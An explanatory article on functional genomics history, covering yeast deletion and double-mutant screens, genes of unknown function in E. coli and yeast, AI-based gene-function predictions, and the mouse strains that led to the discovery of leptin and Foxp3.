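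In 2002, Giaever, Chu and colleagues reported in *Functional profiling of the Saccharomyces cerevisiae genome* that they had deleted 5,916 genes, 96.5% of those they attempted. Of the deleted genes, 1,105 (18.7%) were essential in a rich sugar medium, and geneticists had previously recognised only 57% of these as essential.

Each strain also carries two "barcodes", unique sequences of 20 DNA letters, so researchers can grow thousands of strains together in one flask, extract the DNA, and measure how common each barcode is. This makes a 10% difference in growth rate obvious, though it would be easy to miss in separate colonies. If most strains divide 15 times while one divides only 13.5 times, that strain's share of the flask falls to 2^(−1.5), or about 35%, of what it was.

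Biologists had studied for decades how yeast uses the sugar galactose, but the method still let Giaever and colleagues find ten more genes that yeast needs to grow well on it. One of the ten probably only seemed to matter because deleting it damaged a neighbouring gene. When they compared their results with earlier measurements of gene activity, they found that fewer than 7% of the genes that became more active in galactose were among those yeast needed there. This was controversial because many biologists had assumed that cells increase the activity of the genes they need.

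Many of the early screens' discoveries were new functions for genes that already had names. Giaever and Nislow describe a search for deletions that make yeast bud in the wrong place. It found 127, including 105 in named genes, most of which had never been linked to budding. A search for genes that affect a cell's response to a toxin found 268, of which 226 had names but only 15 had a known link to the toxin. These searches produced many discoveries for the effort involved but did much less to complete the list of gene functions, and hundreds of yeast genes remain unexplained.

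### Almost every deletion matters somewhere

Biologists still had to explain why most deletions seemed to do nothing. In standard conditions, about 19% killed the cell and about 15% slowed its growth. In 2008 Maureen Hillenmeyer and colleagues reported 1,144 tests of the collection with different drugs and stresses. They found that 97% of deletions measurably affected growth in at least one condition.

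The jump from 34% to 97% helps to explain how so many genes had escaped detection. Geneticists had kept yeast in comfortable conditions, where it does not need most of its genes. But with over a thousand tests per gene, some of the effects are bound to be noise. Amini, Holstege and Kemmeren (2017), in *Growth condition dependency is the major cause of non-responsiveness upon genetic perturbation*, note that estimates of the share of seemingly harmless deletions that matter in other conditions range from 37% to 97%, depending on the genes and the tests. VanderSluis, Hess and colleagues (2014), in *Broad metabolic sensitivity profiling of a prototrophic yeast deletion collection*, varied only the food. More than half of the deletions that were harmless in the standard medium slowed growth on at least one other diet. Chance alone would have produced about 30%.

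The problem grows with the number of screens. *Global analysis of the yeast knockout phenome* (Turco, Chang and colleagues, 2023) gathered 14,495 screens of the collection from 531 studies and found that virtually every deletion had a strong effect in at least one, meaning a result more than three standard deviations from that of the typical strain. If errors followed a bell curve, a deletion with no effect would cross that threshold in about 0.27% of screens, or about 20 of the roughly 7,700 that measured growth. One such result is therefore weak evidence that a gene matters.

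Patterns across many screens are more convincing. *Systematic analysis of genome-wide fitness data in yeast reveals novel gene function* (Hillenmeyer, Ericson and colleagues, 2010) showed that if two deletions slow growth in the same conditions, the genes often work together. Turco and colleagues used such patterns to work out the roles of two uncharacterized genes. They also noticed that strains unable to make the amino acid tryptophan were sensitive to 1,138 chemicals, perhaps because many chemicals interfere with how yeast takes in or uses tryptophan. No single screen could have revealed this, and most of the data came from papers other people had already published.

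Some deletions have little effect because another gene does the same job as the missing one. Amini and colleagues examined 784 deletions that hardly changed the activity of other genes. They attributed 17% to a close duplicate of the deleted gene, 12% to a separate pathway with the same function, and the remaining 71% to growth conditions. The last figure may be too high, because they got it by subtraction after using strict criteria for the first two groups.

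### Deleting two genes at once

To find genes that cover for each other, researchers delete two at once and compare the double mutant's growth with what they would expect if the genes were unrelated. They usually assume that the effects of unrelated deletions multiply, so if one deletion reduces growth to 0.9 of normal and another to 0.8, the double mutant should grow at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If it grows at only 0.3, the difference is 0.3 − 0.72 = −0.42, a strong negative interaction. The two genes then probably share a function. For example, they may belong to alternative routes to the same product, so that the cell can manage without one route but not without both.

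The double mutant can also grow better than expected. If both genes act in the same pathway, the first deletion may already have shut it down, so the second does little further harm. Growth might then be 0.8 instead of the expected 0.72, a positive interaction of 0.08.

Charlie Boone, Brenda Andrews and their colleagues in Toronto automated the crosses in 2001. Robots mate one mutant with thousands of others and transfer the offspring through a series of plates on which only the double mutants survive. By 2016 the group had made about 23 million double mutants, covering about 90% of yeast genes, according to *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*. They found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones.

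A single interaction can mislead, because many connect genes with no obvious relationship. A gene's full set of interactions is more useful, because genes that interact with the same partners usually have related functions. Biologists can often guess what a gene of unknown function does from better-understood genes with the most similar interactions, but they still have to test the guess.

### Newer libraries and synthetic chromosomes

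One weakness of the deletion collection is that by the time anyone studies a strain, its cells have lived without the gene for many generations and may have adapted, sometimes through further mutations. *A comprehensive overview of yeast libraries* (Baruch, Schuldiner and Klein, 2025) describes newer collections in which each protein carries a tag that marks it for destruction when researchers add a relative of the plant hormone auxin. Researchers can then watch what happens as the protein disappears, before the cell has time to adjust, even when the gene is essential.

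Making a collection of tagged strains used to mean altering thousands of strains one by one, so few laboratories attempted it. A method called SWAp-Tag has cut the time from months to weeks. It starts from an existing collection with the same replaceable piece of DNA beside almost every gene. A laboratory mates these strains with one that carries a new tag, and the cells swap the tag in. Researchers have used the method to attach enzymes that mark nearby proteins, which can reveal brief contacts between proteins, and sensors that measure hydrogen peroxide in different parts of the cell.

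Old collections have found new uses as well. A 2003 collection of yeast strains, each with a fluorescent tag on a different protein, was made to show where proteins are in the cell. According to Baruch and colleagues, researchers recently used the same strains to pull out each tagged protein with whatever was attached to it, and mapped more than 30,000 interactions.

Most of these libraries use relatives of one laboratory strain, S288C, which has lost some of yeast's natural behaviour. For instance, it does not form the long filaments that some other strains grow when food is short, so researchers made a separate deletion collection in a strain that does.

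In the most radical project, an international group led by Jef Boeke redesigned all sixteen yeast chromosomes and built them from synthetic DNA. The group finished the first in 2014 and announced the last in January 2025, but at that point it had not yet combined all sixteen in one cell. It removed many repeated sequences, moved one class of RNA genes to a chromosome of its own, and replaced one of the three stop codons throughout. These changes test whether yeast needs what the group removed. When a synthetic chromosome slowed growth, the group had to find the change responsible, and some changes that looked harmless had disturbed a nearby gene.

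They also placed a short sequence after most of the non-essential genes. An added enzyme can cut and rejoin the DNA at these sequences. Switching on the enzyme deletes, duplicates and reverses stretches of chromosome at random, so each cell ends up with a different arrangement. Researchers can then select the cells that grow best in some condition and sequence their DNA to see what changed. This resembles Hartwell's mutant hunt, except that mutants can differ from one another by many genes at once.

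## Genes of E. coli and yeast that still have no known function

Biologists have had complete gene lists for baker's yeast since 1996 and for *E. coli* since 1997, but they still don't know what hundreds of the genes on each list do. Published counts of unknown genes in *E. coli* range from 63 to about 2,000, mostly because researchers disagree about what it means to know a gene's function. A falling count therefore doesn't always mean progress.

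### The y-ome

In 1998 Kenneth Rudd proposed a systematic name starting with "y" for each *E. coli* gene of unknown function. Biologists traditionally rename a gene when they first report what it does, but nobody enforces this, and the names became a poor guide to which genes were still not understood. Ghatak, King and colleagues (2019), in *The y-ome defines the 35% of Escherichia coli genes*, counted 173 well-understood genes that still had "y" names and 462 poorly understood genes with other names. They used "y-ome" to mean all the genes that lack experimental evidence of function, whatever their names.

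To find these genes, the researchers combined four databases. A program sorted the genes by keywords in their entries, such as "hypothetical" or "assay", and they settled 334 difficult cases by reading the entries and the literature. Of 4,623 genes, 2,803 were well understood and 1,600 (34.6%) were in the y-ome. The databases held no information on 111 of the 1,600. The remaining 220 were broken genes, or stretches of DNA that had been wrongly listed as genes.

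Their strict standard required evidence of how a gene affects the cell. Experiments on *yihA*, for example, show that its protein binds GTP, a small molecule that many proteins use as a switch, and that cells need the gene to divide normally. The databases did not explain how the gene affects division, so it stayed in the y-ome. Many of the genes Hartwell found in yeast would not have met this standard when he first reported them.

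Moore, Caspi and colleagues at EcoCyc, the main *E. coli* database, later moved about half of the y-ome into a new "partially characterized" class (*Revisiting the y-ome of Escherichia coli*, 2024). That left 738 genes (15.5%) uncharacterized.

New experiments could account for less than a fifth of that 862-gene drop in the count of unknown genes. Chakraborty, Ardern and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering the Proteome of Escherichia coli K-12*, rechecked the original 1,600 genes and found that 158 had since gained experimental evidence of function. Biologists presumably already knew something in 2019 about the other genes that left the count.

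The counts below all describe the same laboratory strain or a very close relative, but some include only protein-coding genes.

| Unknown genes | What made a gene unknown |
|---|---|
| About 2,000 | No experimental evidence linking it to a biological process (a 2015 count) |
| 1,600 | No experimental evidence of how it affects the cell (Ghatak and colleagues) |
| 1,431 | A "y" name, no known pathway and no firm description (a 2009 count) |
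| 738 | Neither well nor partially characterized (Moore and colleagues) |
| 95 | No experimental evidence, and no function predicted from related genes (Chakraborty and colleagues) |
| 63 | No predicted function (a database called COMBREX) |

Some papers still report higher figures. *Whole-proteome structure/function prediction in uropathogenic E. coli* describes more than 30% of the strain's genes as uncharacterized or poorly annotated, based on a score that the protein database UniProt gives each entry for how much information it contains.

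### Yeast and the forecast for 2020

In 2007, Peña-Castillo and Hughes asked why yeast still had more than 1,000 uncharacterized genes. They found that most of these genes had been visible in the first genome sequence. About half contained a recognizable protein domain, a section that resembles part of some other protein, so biologists had clues to work with. Peña-Castillo and Hughes extrapolated that the list of functions would be almost complete by about 2020.

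It wasn't. In June 2023 the main yeast database still described 932 genes as encoding a "protein of unknown function", according to *Did the early full genome sequencing of yeast boost gene function discovery?* (Tantoso, Eisenhaber and colleagues, 2023). The forecast, like Johnston's joke about April 2007, extrapolated a trend that soon flattened. *Hidden in plain sight* put the share of yeast proteins with a known role at 82% in 2018, up from 77% about a decade earlier, and counted 978 without one.

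Tantoso and colleagues now expect the yeast list to take about another 50 years to finish. In *E. coli*, 158 genes left the original y-ome in roughly six years, and at that rate the other 1,442 would take about 55 more. Given what happened to the earlier forecasts, these estimates are more useful as measures of how slow the work has become than as predictions of when it will end.

Yeast counts also depend on definitions. The database has a separate "uncharacterized" label, which, according to Turco and colleagues, means that nobody has confirmed by experiment that the gene makes a protein. The number of genes with this label rose from 669 in August 2016, according to *Saccharomyces cerevisiae metabolism in ecological context*, to 722 in a table in *From beer to breadboards* (2024). A biologist can confirm that a protein exists without learning what it does, which probably explains why the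 count of proteins with unknown functions is higher than the count of uncharacterized genes.

The lowest recent count of uncharacterized yeast genes is 364, from Dietrich, Magwene and McCusker (2023), *Core gene set of the species Saccharomyces cerevisiae*. They compared 94 strains and counted only the 5,885 genes that occur in the same place in more than 95% of them. So roughly half of the uncharacterized genes in the database are missing from many strains, vary in position in many strains, or are probably not genes at all.

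Fission yeast, the species Nurse studied, has the smallest share of unknown genes of any organism with a cell nucleus. Carme, Rutherford and colleagues (2026), in *PomBase in 2026*, report that 616 of the yeast's 5,058 protein-coding genes (12%) had no known role in December 2025. There were 676 in 2018, so the number has fallen by about eight or nine a year.

In both fission yeast counts, a protein is considered known if biologists have assigned it to a broad process, such as DNA replication. Knowing only that it attaches phosphate to other proteins is not enough. But biologists can infer the process from a related gene in another species, as they have for 1,687 fission yeast genes. If the count required experiments in fission yeast itself, nearly half of the genes would be unknown. The y-ome does require experiments, so the figures of 12% and 35% don't show that biologists understand fission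 yeast better than *E. coli*.

### Why the genes stayed unknown

One likely reason is that many of the genes matter only in conditions that laboratories rarely create. Among the 676 unknown fission yeast genes in *Hidden in plain sight*, 3.6% affected growth or survival in standard conditions, and 26.1% did when researchers exposed the cells to particular chemicals. Of the 140 fission yeast proteins whose roles biologists worked out between 2016 and 2018, the largest group, 25, dealt with detoxification. In *E. coli*, Ghatak and colleagues found that y-ome genes tend to be less active than well-understood ones across 78 conditions, as one would expect if the cell was not using them.

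Some of these effects may be false positives, as may some of those behind the finding that 97% of baker's yeast deletions have an effect in at least one condition. Even a real effect often reveals little about a gene's function. Turco and colleagues found at least ten strong effects for 527 of 688 uncharacterized genes, but chance alone could produce that many. Only 46 of the genes had a pattern of effects consistent enough to predict what they do. One of these, *MRX1*, had a pattern like those of genes that help mitochondria make proteins, and separate experiments had already found its protein in mitochondria.

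Other genes may have effects too small to notice in the laboratory but large enough for evolution to keep the gene. Suppose losing a gene slows division by 0.1%. In a barcode experiment lasting 15 divisions, the deletion strain's share of the flask would fall by about 1%, which researchers would probably miss. Over 10,000 generations, its share would fall to about a thousandth of its starting value.

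Geneticists have found most of the genes with large effects in ordinary conditions. *Hidden in plain sight* covers 410 fission yeast proteins of unknown function that have relatives outside the species' immediate group. Only 18 (4.4%) were essential, compared with 29% of the proteins with known roles. In *E. coli*, *Comparative analysis of gene importance in Escherichia coli across growth conditions* (2026) lists only 14 uncharacterized genes among those that cells needed in all three of the liquids tested. All 14 encode very small proteins, which early gene-finding software tended to discard.

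An exception is syn3.0, a bacterium that researchers built with only the 473 genes it needed to grow. Ghatak and colleagues note that about 30% of these had no known function. But the genes came from a species much less studied than *E. coli*, so they had not been through decades of screens.

Backup genes explain some of the remaining cases. Peña-Castillo and Hughes identified 161 uncharacterized yeast genes, a minority of the total, as redundant because their sequences resemble those of other yeast genes. This method misses backups with unrelated sequences, which only experiments with double mutants can reveal.

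Some of the sequences may do nothing useful, and the best way to recognise these is to compare strains and species. In a working gene, natural selection removes many mutations that change the protein but few that leave it the same. Dietrich and colleagues compared yeast strains to look for this pattern, along with other signs such as whether the cell makes RNA from the sequence. They proposed changing about 5% of the entries in the reference genome, partly because some supposed genes were probably errors. Remnants of phages, the viruses that infect bacteria, may account for part of the *E. coli* list. Phage-related words appear in the entries of 12% of y-ome genes, compared with 7% of well-understood ones. Such genes may once have served a phage and do little for the bacterium now, although some prophage genes benefit their host.

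This explanation works less well for fission yeast. Of its 616 genes of unknown function, only 110 are unique to the species, and 369 have relatives outside its genus. Most of those 369 probably do something, because evolution is unlikely to preserve useless genes in such different organisms.

The remaining explanation is how researchers choose what to study. A biologist who already studies DNA repair has good reasons to choose another repair gene, since the tools are already in the lab and a grant committee will recognise the name. *Hidden in plain sight* reports that scientists published more than 33,000 papers with the name of one human cancer gene, p53, in the title between 2007 and 2018. According to The Scientist's *Stepping Into the Unknome*, Thomas Stoeger's team found that researchers often detect little-known human genes in large experiments, but drop them when writing up the results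 and draw attention to famous ones.

Caution seems to be part of why these genes still have no known function, because biologists have not followed up most of the good leads. Fission yeast has 123 unknown genes that humans and other mammals share. In *E. coli*, Ghatak and colleagues found 347 y-ome genes whose activity rises and falls with that of groups of other genes, many of which have known functions. But caution cannot be the whole explanation. Many of the unknown *E. coli* proteins sit in membranes, where their function is hard to test, so a careful researcher might reasonably avoid them.

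Two explanations seem to deserve the most weight, that some genes matter only in unusual conditions and that researchers are cautious about which genes they study, because each has direct evidence and together they cover genes that the other explanations do not. The two probably reinforce each other, since a gene that matters only in an unusual environment will also look unpromising to a cautious researcher.

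### Predictions by AI

Biologists have long guessed at a gene's function by looking for similar genes, and neural networks can now detect fainter similarities. *Functional annotation of enzyme-encoding genes using deep learning with transformer layers* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes DeepECtransformer, a network trained on the sequences of 22 million enzymes. It predicts a protein's EC number, a four-part code for the reaction an enzyme carries out. It assigned codes to 464 of 1,569 y-ome proteins, compared with 82 for the group's previous program.

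Kim and colleagues tested three of the 464 proteins (YgfF, YciO and YjdM) and detected the predicted activity of each in a test tube. This is encouraging, but three proteins are weak evidence about the other 461, and a reaction that an enzyme carries out in a test tube may not be its main job in the cell. In a larger test on about two million enzymes, the program's codes were right about 85% of the time, averaged over the different codes. But many y-ome proteins probably are not enzymes, and a test on enzymes alone could not show how often the program would give a code to a protein that catalyses nothing.

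Chakraborty and colleagues studied the 95 genes whose functions could not be inferred even from related genes. They used machine learning to find groups of genes whose activity rises and falls together across 779 measurements, then added evidence such as neighbouring genes and predicted protein structures. They proposed functions for 32 genes with higher confidence and 29 with lower confidence. For instance, *yhdN* is more active during heat shock, lies near a stress-response gene, and encodes a protein that seems to resemble proteins that help others fold.

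Researchers tested *yhdN* and two other genes by deleting them and comparing the cells' growth with that of normal bacteria, and by measuring how the genes responded to particular conditions. The results matched the predictions. But such tests can show that a gene helps during stress without showing what its protein does, so a gene whose results match the prediction could still belong in the y-ome.

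The two projects produced more than 500 predictions and tested six. Predictions are now easy to make, but each test still takes a biologist's time, so AI has so far done more to suggest what to test than to reduce the number of genes with no known function.

### Rare genes in other strains

The *E. coli* counts above leave out most of the species' genes, because other strains have thousands that K-12 lacks. In *Annotating the pangenome reveals the diversity in the genetic basis*, Ardalani, Phaneuf and colleagues (2026) sorted the metabolic genes in 2,377 complete genomes into 13,515 groups by similarity. Of these groups, 11,866 were rare, present in fewer than 6.8% of strains.

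Most of the rare groups, 8,703 (73%), were broken copies of more common genes. Another 3,055 (26%) were intact but very different versions of genes for reactions *E. coli* already performs, probably acquired from other bacteria. Only 108 (0.9%) added a reaction that the more common genes did not provide. *Identification of specific metabolic capacities associated with major extraintestinal pathogenic Escherichia coli* (2026) similarly found 37,236 gene families but only 3,023 reactions in another collection.

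This suggests that sequencing more strains will mostly turn up new ways of doing familiar chemistry. But Ardalani and colleagues identified metabolic genes by matching them to genes in existing models of metabolism, so they could not have found a gene for a reaction that nobody had described. They also had no reason to include genes outside metabolism, such as those for retrons and other defences against phages.

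### Unexplored room or leftovers

Some entries on the list of E. coli and yeast genes with no known function are errors, and some are probably remnants of phages. Other genes may have such small effects that finding their functions would teach biologists little. Counting every gene on the list as a future discovery would therefore exaggerate how much is left to learn.

Biologists also know of activities in the cell that they haven't matched to a gene. In the 1980s geneticists detected an enzyme in fission yeast that helps break down a nitrogen-containing compound, and named its gene *all1*. Carme and colleagues report that more than 40 years later nobody has found where *all1* is in the genome, although they suggest an uncharacterized gene that might be it. Their list of such unmatched activities consists mostly of transporters that must carry a chemical from the compartment where the cell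 makes it to the one where the cell uses it. At least some of the genes with no known function must be responsible for these activities.

Biologists also can't easily tell in advance which unknown genes are worth studying. For more than 30 years, a biologist could have dismissed retrons as useless, since cells without them grew normally and only some strains had them. The 123 unknown fission yeast genes shared with mammals look like better prospects, but retrons would have ranked near the bottom if genes were judged by how widely they are shared.

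## The mouse: old strains that answered new questions

Some mouse strains went unexplained even longer than retrons did. In 1949 two American laboratories each noticed mice with a new inherited disease, and geneticists bred both strains for decades without knowing which genes caused the diseases. Researchers eventually used one strain to discover leptin, a hormone that limits appetite, in 1994, and the other to identify *Foxp3*, a gene that keeps the immune system from attacking the body, in 2001. Both discoveries relied on mice so alike that they accept each other's tissue.

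### Making mice nearly identical

A mouse has two copies of most genes, and in a wild mouse the two often differ. When a brother and sister mate, their young may inherit the same ancestral copy from both parents. If brothers and sisters mate in every generation, the share of genes with two different copies soon starts falling by about 19% a generation. After 20 generations, it is less than 2% of its starting level. *Major histocompatibility complex* explains that biologists call a strain inbred from about this point, when all its members are virtually identical.

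Clarence Cook Little, a student at Harvard, began the first inbred mouse strain in 1909 from a single pair, according to Mouse Genome Informatics. In 1929 he founded the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, which now supplies mice to biologists worldwide. He brought a black strain descended from the mice of Abbie Lathrop, a commercial breeder. Most biologists know it as C57BL/6, according to the Doherty Institute.

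*Mouse Genetics* explains that two mice can share a strain name only if both descend from the same inbred pair through brother–sister matings. Strains still change as new mutations occur. Lewis, in *Immune Defect Detected in Knockout Mice*, reports that some commercial C57BL/6 mice had an unnoticed mutation that affects immunity and might have distorted published results. Separate colonies also diverge genetically. *Subline divergence within LC Strong's C3H and CBA inbred mouse strains* counts at least 20 distinct branches of two old strains. One of these branches is C3H/HeJ, in which Beutler found the *Tlr4* mutation.

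### Why mice reject transplants

Mice usually reject tissue from another strain and accept it from their own. Little and the pathologist Ernest Tyzzer tried to count the genes responsible. They crossed two kinds of mice and transplanted a tumour from one of the original kinds into the grandchildren. A grandchild accepts the tumour only if it inherited at least one copy of each of these genes from the tumour's strain. The chance of this is 3/4 for one gene and (3/4)^*n* for *n* genes, or about 1.3% for 15 genes. From the small share of mice that accepted the tumour, Little and Tyzzer estimated that there were 14 or 15 genes, but they could not tell which ones.

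George Snell of the Jackson Laboratory found a way to separate them, which he describes in his Nobel lecture (Snell, 1980, *Studies in Histocompatibility*). He crossed strains A and B, then kept mating the descendants back to strain A. Every second generation he gave the mice a tumour from strain A and bred only from those that rejected it. Mating back to A steadily replaced B's genes, but a mouse could reject the tumour only if it still had a rejection gene from B. After at least 14 generations, Snell had mice almost identical to strain A except for a short stretch of DNA around that gene.

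A fire destroyed George Snell's first crosses in 1947, and he started again the next year. Of the first 32 lines he completed, 26 differed from their partner strain in the same region of DNA, H-2. He and Peter Gorer, a visitor from London, had already located this region by another method. Skin grafts also failed much faster between mice that differed at H-2 than between mice that differed at the other genes he tested.

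Mice do not receive transplants in nature, so Snell thought the H-2 genes' effect on grafts was probably unrelated to their natural function. Peter Doherty and Rolf Zinkernagel worked out that function in the 1970s. T cells, a type of white blood cell, recognise a virus only when an infected cell displays it on molecules that these genes encode. Humans have a similar set of genes. By 1980 the Jackson Laboratory was sending out 87,000 mice a year from the ten most popular lines of this kind, which biologists were using to study immunity in general.

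### The obese mouse

The Jackson Laboratory's obese mouse was born in 1949, according to the BBVA Foundation, and Snell and two others described it in print the following year. It ate voraciously and grew to three times the normal weight. Crosses soon showed that a single gene was responsible, but nobody had a way to find it. The biochemist Douglas Coleman arrived in 1958 and recalls in *A historical perspective on leptin* (2010) that no one else at the laboratory was studying the strain at the time.

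In 1965 a second fat mouse turned up, this one with severe diabetes. According to Neill (2010), the colleague who asked Coleman to examine it was studying another disease and lost interest when he told her it was diabetic. Coleman persuaded her that it was worth a paper.

He wondered whether something in the blood controlled the mice's weight, so he surgically joined pairs of mice along their sides so that a little blood passed between them.

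| Pair | Result |
|---|---|
| Diabetic and normal | The normal mouse stopped eating and starved |
| Diabetic and obese | The obese mouse stopped eating and starved |
| Obese and normal | The obese mouse ate less and gained less weight, and the normal mouse was unaffected |

Coleman concluded that the diabetic mouse makes large amounts of a substance that suppresses appetite but cannot respond to it, perhaps because it lacks a working receptor. The obese mouse can respond to the substance but cannot make it. A normal mouse makes enough to make an obese partner eat less, but not enough to kill it.

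At first Coleman worried that the normal mice starved only because a much heavier partner dragged them away from their food. Joining a diabetic mouse to an obese one of the same weight would settle this, but the two mutations were in different inbred strains, and mice from different strains reject each other. He spent years breeding each mutation into the other's strain. In the process he discovered that either mutation caused severe diabetes in one strain and only mild, temporary diabetes in the other. As of 2010, biologists had not identified the genes behind that difference.

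Coleman published the decisive pairings in 1973. Many obesity researchers still regarded overeating as a matter of willpower, while others began looking for the hormone. In 1979 Rosalyn Yalow proposed that it was cholecystokinin, a known gut hormone. Jeffrey Friedman and his collaborators tested this by mapping the gene for cholecystokinin. They found it on chromosome 9, whereas the obese mutation is on chromosome 6 and the diabetic one on chromosome 4. Coleman correctly suspected that fat tissue made the hormone, but he searched for it among fatty substances, and it is a protein.

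Friedman, at Rockefeller University, found the gene by positional cloning, a way to identify a gene from its place on a chromosome without knowing what it makes. His group crossed obese mice with other strains and examined more than 1,600 descendants for stretches of DNA always inherited along with obesity. Following Sturtevant's reasoning, the group excluded any stretch that crossing over had separated from the mutation, and with more mice it could exclude DNA closer to the gene. This left about 300,000 DNA letters. One of the first three genes the group isolated there was active only in fat. It was about 20 times more active than normal in one obese strain and inactive in another that had arisen separately.

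Friedman published the gene in 1994, 45 years after the obese mouse was born and 21 years after Coleman's decisive pairings. The following year he named the hormone leptin and reported that diabetic mice make too much of it, as Coleman had predicted. Other researchers found leptin's receptor, which is encoded by the gene that is defective in diabetic mice. Leptin injections have transformed the lives of the few people who cannot make the hormone, but they do little for most people with obesity.

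By 1973 Coleman had a precise question and the right animals, but he could not isolate an unknown hormone chemically. Positional cloning later let Friedman find the gene without isolating the hormone first. He needed the old strain to locate the gene and the second obese strain to be confident that he had the right one.

### The scurfy mouse

William and Liane Russell moved to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in 1947 to study how radiation affects inheritance in mammals. Their "Mouse House" held more than a quarter of a million mice at its peak, according to ORNL's *The house the Russells built*. In 1949 some males in one strain were born with scaly skin and swollen spleens and lymph nodes, and died at about three weeks. The staff called them scurfy. Ramsdell (2003) notes in *Foxp3 and natural regulatory T cells* that the mutation, ironically, came from an unirradiated control animal.

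Only males fell ill, so the Russells concluded that the gene was on the X chromosome, as Morgan had with white eyes. Affected males died too young to breed, but females with one mutated and one normal copy stayed healthy and passed the mutation to half their sons. Oak Ridge maintained the strain through these females for more than 45 years, according to the Institute for Systems Biology.

Nobody could have explained the disease in 1949, because biologists did not yet know about T cells. They learned of them through the work of Jacques Miller, who showed in 1961 that the thymus, an organ in the chest, is essential to immunity. The Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025) covers the later history. By the late 1980s, biologists had evidence that the thymus destroys T cells that would attack the body, but some escape, and it was unclear what restrained them. Immunologists had proposed "suppressor"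 T cells in the 1970s, but most immunologists gave up the idea after part of the evidence turned out to be false.

Shimon Sakaguchi, in Japan, did not. His colleagues had found that removing the thymus from mice three days after birth made their immune systems attack their own organs. In the early 1980s he prevented this by injecting T cells from genetically identical mice. He then spent more than a decade working out which T cells prevented the disease. In 1995 he reported that they have a protein called CD25 on their surface. He took T cells from healthy mice, removed those with CD25, and gave the rest to mice that had no thymus. These mice developed inflammation of the thyroid, stomach and other organs unless he soon gave them the missing cells. Many immunologists still doubted that these regulatory T cells were a distinct type, partly because ordinary T cells also make some CD25 when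 they are active.

Meanwhile, at a biotechnology company near Seattle, Mary Brunkow and Fred Ramsdell were looking for the scurfy gene. They narrowed the search from the X chromosome's 170 million DNA letters to about 500,000, which contained around 20 genes. They compared these genes one by one with the versions in healthy mice, and found the fault in the last one. Two extra DNA letters garbled the rest of the gene's instructions and cut its protein short. Adding a normal copy to scurfy males prevented the disease. In 2001 they published the gene as *Foxp3* and, with collaborators, showed that mutations in the human version cause IPEX, a rare disease that kills young boys unless they receive a stem cell transplant.

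In 2003 Sakaguchi's group connected the two lines of work by showing that *Foxp3* was active in the T cells with CD25, and that adding the gene to ordinary T cells turned them into regulatory ones. Ramsdell's group reported soon afterwards that scurfy mice have no regulatory T cells. Brunkow, Ramsdell and Sakaguchi shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physiology or Medicine.

Researchers identified the gene 52 years after the scurfy strain appeared and linked it to regulatory T cells two years later. Positional cloning again revealed the gene, and work that took years in the 1990s would now take days, according to the Nobel Prize's *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025). But explaining the disease also required knowing about regulatory T cells, which Sakaguchi had identified without using scurfy mice.

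Biologists might have found the gene without the strain, but probably somewhat later and with weaker evidence at first. In 2000, a year before Brunkow and Ramsdell's paper, Talal Chatila's group reported mutations in the human gene in boys with the disease. This was strong evidence, but it did not prove that the mutations caused the disease. Curing scurfy mice with a normal copy of the gene showed that the mouse mutation caused theirs.

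### Disabling genes on purpose

Coleman and the Russells had to wait for a useful mutation to appear. Since the late 1980s, geneticists have been able to disable, or knock out, a mouse gene of their choice. They start with embryonic stem cells, which come from a very early embryo and can develop into any tissue. As in the yeast deletion project, they add DNA designed to replace the target gene. Mouse cells seldom put such DNA in the right place, so geneticists use drugs to kill the cells that did not take it up, then test the survivors to find those with the DNA in the right place.

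They inject the correctly altered cells into another early embryo, often from a strain with a different coat colour. The resulting mouse is a patchwork of both kinds of cell. If some of its sperm come from the altered cells, some of its young inherit one disabled copy of the gene. When two of the young with a disabled copy mate, a quarter of their offspring should have no working copy.

Many knockout mice die before birth, which shows that the missing gene is essential but not what it does later in life. In 1994 Klaus Rajewsky's laboratory in Cologne made a mouse in which a gene could be disabled in just one type of cell, as Jaffe describes in *Ongoing Battle over Transgenic Mice*. Geneticists now also use CRISPR to make knockouts directly in embryos, without stem cells.

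Even so, biologists kept returning to the same genes. After 30 years of the method, they still did not know what most mouse genes do in the living animal, according to *A resource of targeted mutant mouse lines for 5,061 genes* (2021). The paper comes from the International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium, a group of laboratories that aims to knock out every protein-coding mouse gene with a human counterpart. For 2,850 of the 5,061 genes, nobody had made an equivalent mutant mouse before.

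The consortium had data on 8,901 genes in May 2024 and on 9,605 genes, from 10,341 mutant lines, in April 2026 (IMPC, 2026). Its newest release, of 16 November 2026, lists 10,557 lines but gives no total for genes. The mouse has somewhat more than 20,000 protein-coding genes, so the programme has covered a little under half of them. It has recently added about 370 genes a year. At that rate, it would need about 20 more years to cover the mouse genes that have human counterparts, if there are some 17,000 of them. It may not finish, since in November 2025 the consortium asked biologists how much they wanted it to continue with the remaining genes.

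Knocking out every mouse gene would not show what every gene does. The consortium runs standard tests on at least seven males and seven females from each line, according to *Systematic Ocular Phenotyping of Knockout Mouse Lines*. Groups that small will reveal large effects but miss many slight ones, and as in yeast, a gene may matter only in conditions nobody has tested. The mice are still useful to other biologists, who can order a line when they become interested in its gene. More than 8,000 papers have relied on the consortium's data or materials, according to *International Mouse Phenotyping Consortium Portal*.

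### Deciding what to keep

In 1949 nobody could have known how useful the scurfy strain would be, because its use depended on a type of cell that biologists had not discovered and on methods for reading DNA that did not exist. Even in the 1990s, Steven Ziegler, who helped to locate the gene, told the Benaroya Research Institute that he had "no idea what we were looking at". The company that paid for the search ended its research in Washington state in 2004, according to GeekWire's *From the scurfy mouse to the Nobel Prize*.

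A stored mutant is most valuable while its gene is unknown. After Brunkow and Ramsdell identified *Foxp3*, Alexander Rudensky's group could knock it out in other mice, and by 2003 they had produced much the same disease. If Oak Ridge had lost the scurfy strain after 2001, geneticists could have made a replacement, but before then they would not have known which gene to disable.

But leptin and *Foxp3* are famous successes, and most stored strains never led to anything comparable. Snell and his collaborators started 206 lines, completed 92 and still kept 61 in 1980. To judge whether storage is worth the money, we would have to compare the cost of keeping all the strains with the value of the discoveries from a few. If an archive keeps 1,000 strains for 50 years and one of them leads to a major discovery, the archive has paid for 50,000 strain-years of upkeep to get it. That could be a bargain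 for frozen embryos or sperm, and very expensive for live mice that someone has to feed and breed.

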